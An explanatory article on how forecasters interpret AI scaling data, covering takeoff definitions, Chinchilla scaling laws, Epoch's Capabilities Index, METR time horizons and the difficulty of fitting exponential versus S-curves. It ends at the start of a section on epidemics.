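# Sudden takeoff, gradual trend or plateau: how people read AI scaling data differently

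## What do people mean by a sudden takeoff, a gradual trend and a plateau?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world accelerate sharply. Researchers, economists and forecasters have argued for years about whether such a period will come and how it would unfold. Most of them look at the same charts, which show the abilities of AI systems rising year after year as companies spend more on computing power, data and research. They disagree about how the lines will continue, and most of their views fall into four groups.

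| Position | What happens to the line |
|---|---|
| Discontinuous takeoff | Ability jumps well above what the earlier trend predicted and soon leaves human level far behind |
| Fast continuous takeoff | The line bends upward until change is very rapid, but no single step leaves the curve |
| Steady trend | Gains go on at about the pace of recent years |
| Plateau | Gains slow down lastingly, although investment continues |

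A discontinuity is a jump, which people often measure in years of normal progress. If a test score has risen 10 points a year and a new system adds 50 points at once, that is a discontinuity of about five years. A bend, or "trend break", is a lasting change in the slope of the trend. For example, the yearly gain might go from 10 points to 20 and stay there, without any point on the chart being far above the ones next to it.

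The clause about investment matters for the plateau because progress might also stall if companies ran short of money and stopped building larger systems, which would be poor evidence that the methods themselves had reached their limits. The word "steady" can also mislead anyone who hasn't looked at the axes. Many AI charts use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, so a steady trend can still bring large changes within a decade.

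### Speed, shape and yardstick

Matthew Barnett complained in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff would, when asked to define it, turn out to mean something quite different from what Barnett had assumed. Much of the confusion comes from mixing up three questions: how fast the change is, whether it departs suddenly from the earlier trend, and what the trend measures.

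A takeoff can be both smooth and fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticises the use of "slow" to mean "smooth", because a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a jumpy one.

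The choice of measure causes more trouble, because people seldom state it. One person may be measuring what AI systems can do, another the number of months between two milestones, and a third the output of the world economy. The same future can look sudden by one measure and gradual by another. Switching between measures has been part of the debate's history.

### From "foom" to doubling times

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had the best-known early debate on the subject in blog posts from late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky held that once an AI could improve its own design, its ability would either peter out or shoot upward, which they both called "foom". He thought gradual improvement was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also thought foom would probably happen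 in a single system, inside a single project.

Hanson doubted that one small team could get ahead of everyone else. He thought most tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. Engelbart predicted much of the future correctly, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team did not displace any competitors.

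The exact speed of the takeoff mattered less in this debate than the word "foom" suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that past projects had kept secrets for two years. Much of their disagreement was about whether the change would stay local and whether anyone outside could react.

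Hanson, the gradualist in this debate, also expected drastic change. Earlier in 2008, Hanson had published a forecast in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*. By the estimates Hanson used, world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era, and each of the last two great transitions had multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250. Hanson wrote that if machines able to do most human mental work set off another transition of that kind, the economy would double every week to month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months, which is still drastically faster than today's growth.) Hanson's version was gradual in that the change would run through the whole economy rather than through one machine in one laboratory, but it would still overturn the world within a few years.

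The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Yudkowsky's two-year foom would count as moderate. A takeoff's start and end are also unclear, because people disagree about which system first reaches human level and how far beyond it "superintelligence" lies.

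In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead. A takeoff is slow by this test if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before output first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Christiano thought weaker AI systems would transform the world before the most powerful ones arrived.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the speed of takeoff matters so much in practice. In a slow takeoff, governments and companies can see that something enormous is under way, and researchers can study systems slightly below human level before they face anything stronger. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning, safety methods must be ready in advance, and whoever has the first such system may control what follows. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff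 about one chance in three.

### How slow is "slow"?

Christiano's definition describes faster growth than its doubling times suggest at first. An economy that doubles in *n* years grows by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*n* each year. For a four-year doubling, that factor is about 1.19, or 19% growth a year.

| World output doubles in | Growth per year | Output after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
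| 25 years (roughly today) | 2.8% | 1.3 times as large |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 times |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 times |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times |

Astral Codex Ten puts the world economy's current doubling time at 25 years. The four-year doubling in the "slow" case would mean growth almost seven times as fast as today's, and it would come before the one-year doubling. Even by Hanson's estimate of 15 years for the industrial era, a four-year doubling would be far faster than any the world economy has had.

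In one simple path that passes the test, output doubles in eight years, then in four, two and one, growing sixteenfold in fifteen years. Growth speeds up without an abrupt break between one year and the next, since each doubling takes half as long as the last. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. If the pattern could continue, the remaining doublings would take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and all of them would fit into one further year. Physical limits would intervene before then. This path is still a "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense, although nobody living through it would call it slow.

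AI Impacts searched estimates of world output since 10,000 BC for sudden takeoffs, meaning doublings in *n* years with no earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for such remote times are largely guesswork. The Industrial Revolution is more telling, because it was a slow takeoff by this measure.

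Christiano's test applies only to futures in which output at some point doubles within a year. If growth stays near 3% a year forever, that never happens, and the words "slow" and "fast" don't apply. So a person who expects a steady trend and a person who expects a slow takeoff may both call themselves gradualists, even though the first expects an economy a third larger in ten years and the second expects one that may be several times larger and still speeding up.

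### Smooth ability, sudden output

World output is also a poor guide to what the technology itself is doing. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes the point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part it does not. As an invented example, suppose the ordinary economy starts at 100 and grows 3% a year, while the AI-driven part starts at 0.05 and grows tenfold every year.

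| Year | AI-driven output | Other output | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 103 | 103.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 5 | 106 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 50 | 109 | 159 | 43% |
| 4 | 500 | 113 | 613 | 285% |

The AI-driven part of output grows at a constant rate throughout, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Yet total output more than doubles in the fourth year, after growing only about 64% over the previous four years, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Someone following the AI chart would have seen it coming, but someone following only the national accounts would have had just a year or two of unusual figures as warning.

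Ability and output can diverge for other reasons. Yudkowsky objected to the output test partly because regulators may keep useful systems off the market. Economic output could then stay flat while the systems became more capable.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI development, prefers a different measure. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months with little visible effect on physical technology, then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the view people call slow, AI also needs automated factories and chip plants to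 improve itself. This takes longer and visibly changes the physical world sooner, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated research would only speed progress up modestly or keep it from slowing.

Cotra adds that a chart of AI's cognitive abilities would look smooth throughout, even in the scenario where physical technology advances suddenly. A forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, expect a continuous takeoff in AI's abilities and a near-vertical one in their results.

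Whether takeoff looks sudden or gradual also depends on where you start measuring. The *Takeoff speeds report*, which describes Tom Davidson's detailed model of takeoff, separates takeoff in AI's abilities from takeoff in its impact on the world. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave probabilities for how long it would take to go from 20% automation to full automation, assuming AI matches people across cognitive work before 2100.

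| Takeoff takes less than | Clock runs on cognitive tasks in the world economy | Clock runs on AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 10% | not given |
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Both columns describe the same set of beliefs. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it could readily do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than a fifth of the research. Takeoff therefore starts later and looks shorter when measured across the economy. A reader who saw the two columns in separate articles might well think they came from two forecasters who disagreed.

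### Who expects what today

Present-day voices fall into the four positions roughly as follows, though several of them spread their bets.

- **Discontinuous takeoff:** Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom and Doom 1* that a smooth takeoff would need some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and cannot see what it would be. Yudkowsky still stands for this position too.
- **Fast continuous takeoff:** Davidson and Christiano belong here on balance, as does the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose takeoff model Cotra cites as an example of rapid but smooth growth in ability.
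- **Steady trend:** The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan treats AI as a "normal technology" that will change the world over decades, and the economist Tyler Cowen expects a relatively slow takeoff.
- **Plateau:** The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave this position its slogan in a 2022 essay with the title *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

The last two positions differ more than their shared label, "sceptic", suggests. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI's abilities are growing rapidly and doubt only that the consequences will be as fast and as large as believers in imminent superintelligence expect. In his view, responsible sceptics avoid confidently announcing that deep learning is about to hit a wall. Years of further rapid gains on tests of ability would contradict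 a plateau forecast, but they could be consistent with Narayanan's position if the wider world changed slowly.

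## What does the scaling data measure, and where does it stand?

People in all four camps base their arguments mostly on three series of measurements: the pretraining loss of language models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. These measure different things in different units, so the trend line for one can bend while another stays straight.

| Series | What it measures | Unit | Level in late 2026 |
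|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | How badly a base model predicts unseen text | Nats per token (lower is better) | No common public figure |
| ECI | Performance across dozens of standard tests | Points on an arbitrary scale | A little above 166 (October) |
| Time horizon | Length of software task that a model completes half the time | Human working time | About one working week (November) |

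Loss measures performance in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. This stage produces a "base model", which developers then train further to answer questions, reason and use tools. The other two series measure models after this further training.

### Pretraining loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and zero if it was one. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training. They also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of this average loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice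 among seven equally likely tokens.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as training grows. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and which takes its name from one of their models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

| Symbol | Meaning | 2022 value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss | (the result) |
| N | Number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model | (the developer's choice) |
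| D | Number of tokens in the training text | (the developer's choice) |
| E | Loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data | 1.69 |
| A and a | Size of the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and how fast it shrinks | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| B and b | Size of the penalty for limited data, and how fast it shrinks | 410.7 and 0.28 |

E is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of reading would let anyone predict with certainty how a stranger's sentence will end. The loss above E is the reducible loss, which more parameters and data can remove.

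Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute for a training run is about 6 × N × D. On a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model or use more data. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. If developers always choose that split, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the power is −0.154, and 10^−0.154 is about 0.70. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss.

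Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Starting from there and growing parameters and data equally, the 2022 formula gives:

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.227 | 1.92 | 6.8 |
| 10 times as much | 0.160 | 1.85 | 6.4 |
| 100 times | 0.113 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 times | 0.080 | 1.77 | 5.9 |

A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only about 8%, but it removes almost two thirds of the part that can be removed, called the reducible loss. The total loss therefore appears to flatten out when charted, even though the reducible loss follows close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

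The 2022 numbers are now mostly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, refitted the formula to 240 data points and estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on 4,000 resamples of the data. The new exponents were 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The original values of A, B and a were compatible with the data, but those of b and E were well outside the range it supported. With the new exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%. The correction to E may matter more to anyone arguing about a plateau. Researchers can't observe E directly, so they infer it by extending a fitted curve far beyond any model trained so far.

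Estimates of the best split between parameters and data have changed even more. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) criticises a common shortcut, in which researchers train models of several sizes on the same compute budget, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point as the best size. The paper also collects published exponents for how fast the best model size grows with compute. On web text they range from 0.45 to 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 2.8 to 5.4 times as large, depending on the exponent. The Chinese company DeepSeek got 0.45 with an early version of its training text and 0.52 with a later one. A scaling law describes one training recipe, and changing the recipe changes the law's constants.

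There is no single current value of pretraining loss, because a loss on novels can't be compared with a loss on computer code, or with a loss from a model that cuts text into different tokens. Companies have mostly kept their figures private, though OpenAI and Anthropic have published some loss curves. The formula also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. If a company spends more on teaching a finished base model to reason, neither N nor D changes.

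### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score, to find out whether a model can do something new, such as fix a bug that it couldn't fix before. They can't learn this from a drop in loss from 1.92 to 1.85. But once the leading models score close to 100% on a benchmark, a chart of its scores goes flat even if the models keep getting better.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built the ECI to get round this. Epoch AI counted 41 benchmarks in the index in June 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which resembles the item-response theory that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. If several models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second test is. With enough of these overlaps, Epoch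 AI can put all the tests on one scale and compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if they have no tests in common.

The statistical fit estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so as to match the observed scores as well as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point as capability changes. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4.

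| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The improvement that an ECI point represents depends on the test. A ten-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI, but by only a little over 2 on WeirdML.

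A score on the index has no absolute meaning. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and every other score is relative to those two. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a ten-point step should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the logistic curve in the formula, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Epoch AI also reports that when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

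The fit uses nothing except benchmark scores. It contains no release dates and no information about compute, so if the scores rise steadily over time, that is a finding about the models and no assumption has forced it. These are some of the models that led the index when they came out, as Epoch AI scored them on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
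| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | (fixed) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the record-setting models. One covers ordinary language models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and rises 6 points a year. The other rises 14 points a year and starts in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1 models, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. By the launch-time conversion, 14 points a year would mean the time horizon doubles about every four months.

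Newer models have stayed close to the second line. Extending that line to 22 October 2026 gives 167, with a 90% range of 164 to 173 for the next record-setting model. A day later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. By November, two newer releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the lead, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

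A lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide, equal to over five months of progress at the current pace. Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together and every new result can shift the old ones. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Fable 5.1 at 164, two points below the October figure. Epoch AI has also switched to a Bayesian model, which gives better-founded error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

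A single score also hides how a model's ability varies by subject. Lee scores GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in programming, while Fable 5.1 scores 167 in programming. Which of the two models is ahead depends on the work. The benchmarks have other weaknesses. Developers can train their models towards popular tests, and they choose which results to publish. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which limits selective publication more than it limits training towards the tests.

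### Time horizon

The time horizon is measured in hours and minutes, which is probably why it became the most famous of the three. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In its announcement of the paper, METR (2025) wrote that task length should be a sensible measure of difficulty because AI agents seldom lacked the knowledge for any single step and more often failed to string many steps together.

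To measure how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid successes, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. The suite they analysed had 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to many hours of programming. A program scores every answer.

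Then the AI gets the same instructions and tools. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model normally attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c − k × log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The constant c reflects how able the model is, and k is how much the log-odds of success drop each time the task doubles in length. As an invented example, take c = 4.2 and k = 0.6, with t in minutes. The curve crosses 50% where log2(t) is 7, so the 50% time horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes. The model would succeed at 65% of tasks half as long and 35% of tasks twice as long. Its 80% time horizon would be 26 minutes. METR publishes both horizons. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very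 short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for two hours. The AI is usually several times faster when it succeeds. The human is also assumed to be new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a recent hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours and failed every time on another third.

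A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Debugging a complicated system is closer to what METR means by a long task, since each repair exposes faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated the doubling time separately for recent years. The latest figure comes from Faisal (2026), who cites The Information's reporting in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

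| Period | Doubling time | Growth of the horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend from 2019 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached four hours and 50 minutes, the example used in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. By November 2026, according to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That fits the reported pace well, since a horizon of four hours and 50 minutes that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours after eleven months.

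### Running out of tasks

These rapid gains have made the horizon difficult to measure. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model solves nearly every task in the suite, the length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

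In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, already doubted that colleagues could produce enough similar new tasks to keep measuring the best agents through the end of the year. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents had completed some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. Cotra thought this was better than their measured time horizons suggested.

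Longer tasks are also expensive to place on the scale. Four human attempts at one 40-hour task take about 160 hours of skilled work.

METR's larger update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the gains continue but have become harder to measure. METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

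The exponential trend in the update therefore covers work whose success a program can check. Developers can train models on such work by trial and error, using the automatic check as the reward, and this has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics. Training models this way to choose a research direction is much harder, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was right. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the "normal technology" argument with Narayanan, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Horizons may also be shorter for real work inside AI companies, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is manyfold.

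The chart has therefore changed while in use. A week-long horizon from the new suite and a four-minute horizon from 2023 use the same unit but were measured on largely different tasks.

### How exact are the horizons?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using data up to May 2026 on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line that this assumption implies with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The line was about right for most task lengths, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was not much harder for an AI than a 3-minute one.

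Equal distances on METR's chart can therefore represent different amounts of progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability was enough to move a model across the flat stretch. The revised curve changes the estimates most for GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original error ranges. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

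Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and found that METR's published horizons matched these estimates almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's line may track ability on this suite well even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

They also found that a model's attempts at the same task were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if all runs were independent. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than attempts at six different tasks, so adding more runs is a poor substitute for adding more tasks.

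The flat stretch matters for future trends because nobody knows whether there are others. The longest tasks in this data take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate among tasks that take weeks. If it rose more slowly there, horizons could increase sharply without any unusual gain in ability. If it rose faster, they could stall even though models kept improving at the same pace.

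The human times are also uncertain. METR's calculation treats them as exact, although many rest on a few attempts or on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on 29 November 2026, carried this uncertainty through to the final results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Error ranges widen by 14% |
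| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Suppose a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The contrast arises because, if all human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor. Correcting the error moves the whole line down without changing its slope. A measured horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 hours, or 92 if the human times are too short. Either error is a factor of 2.3, which equals a little over four months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The exact level of the horizon therefore matters much less for long-range forecasts than its growth rate.

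ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the slope. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy tasks could have, which would compress the long end of the scale. In that case, horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. Checking this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

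## How can the same points support different curves?

Two people can accept every measurement on a chart of AI progress and still extend the trend differently. To draw a trend line, they have to choose the axis, the starting date, the AI models to include and the type of curve, and decide whether the trend may break partway. More than one option is usually reasonable, and each choice can move a forecast by years.

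### Choosing the axis

This example uses four invented models, released a year apart, each with four times the time horizon of the one before. The last column uses METR's success formula, with the log-odds of success falling by 0.6 each time a task doubles in length.

| Release | Time horizon in minutes | Doublings since the first model | Success on 16-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 16 | 0 | 50% |
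| Year 1 | 64 | 2 | 77% |
| Year 2 | 256 | 4 | 92% |
| Year 3 | 1,024 | 6 | 97% |

The yearly gains are 48, 192 and 768 minutes, which looks like a takeoff. Measured in doublings, the gain is two every year, a steady trend. On the fixed test, the gains shrink from 27 points to 15 and then about 6, which looks like a plateau. All three columns accurately describe the same models.

Ability has no natural unit, and nobody has shown that an ECI point or a doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of ability everywhere on its scale. In the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, a doubling of the time horizon takes less improvement than elsewhere. Stretching part of a scale keeps the models in the same order but can turn a straight line into a bent one, so whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it.

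The same gain in time horizon can look like a jump when measured in hours and a modest step when measured in doublings. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, against four hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In hours, this gain was larger than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it was about 1.3, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Whether there appears to be any progress at all can also depend on which of the two main indices is used. In a set of Epoch AI scores from early 2026, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were level on the ECI, at 149.9 and 150, though Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's.

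Some questions determine which axis to use. Someone who wants to know when AI will be able to complete a month-long programming project has a good reason to count in hours. There is no such reason when the question is whether AI is becoming "smarter" at a growing rate, so the answer depends on the axis chosen.

### An exponential and an S-curve

People who expect a plateau often point out that no exponential can continue forever. Growth usually slows as it approaches some limit, which gives an S-curve, also called a sigmoid. The most common kind is the logistic curve, which follows this equation:

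growth per unit of time = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. Absolute growth is fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, after which each step adds less than the last.

Suppose one series starts at 1 and doubles at every step, and an S-curve starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000.

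| Step | Exponential | S-curve | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 2.02 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 5.10 |

If each measurement may be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the gap between the curves is smaller than the error until about step 9, one doubling before the turning point. If the error may be a factor of 2, the gap is hidden until the turning point. METR says the uncertainty in its horizons is often a factor of 2 in both directions. Many measurements together give a more accurate estimate than one because some of their errors cancel, but METR has few record-setting models, and they were tested on the same tasks.

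The height of the ceiling is even harder to see. With a ceiling of 10,000, the S-curve would be at 126 at step 7 instead of 113. That 11% difference would be barely visible on a logarithmic chart, but the higher ceiling would delay the turning point by 3.3 steps, or a year at a doubling time of 3.6 months. So a person can be certain that AI progress has a ceiling and still have almost no idea when it will noticeably slow progress.

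*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate k and very little about the ceiling L, while the reverse is true after the turning point. It also constructs a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential part would reveal nothing about where the ceiling is. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to early data will get a precise-looking ceiling, but the precision comes from the choice of formula.

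They found two common faults in S-curve forecasts. The estimated turning point tends to fall close to the date of the forecast, and the estimated ceiling is very uncertain. Early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, which fits the first fault, because a logistic curve turns at half its ceiling. Forecasts of "peak oil" show how long the first fault can persist. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Others kept predicting an imminent world peak for decades while production rose, even though oil is finite.

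Knowing something about the process behind the data, such as its growth rate, helps in estimating where a curve will level off. In one simulation, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from before the turning point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they already knew it, though any single estimate could be much further off.

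### What epidemics teach about turning points

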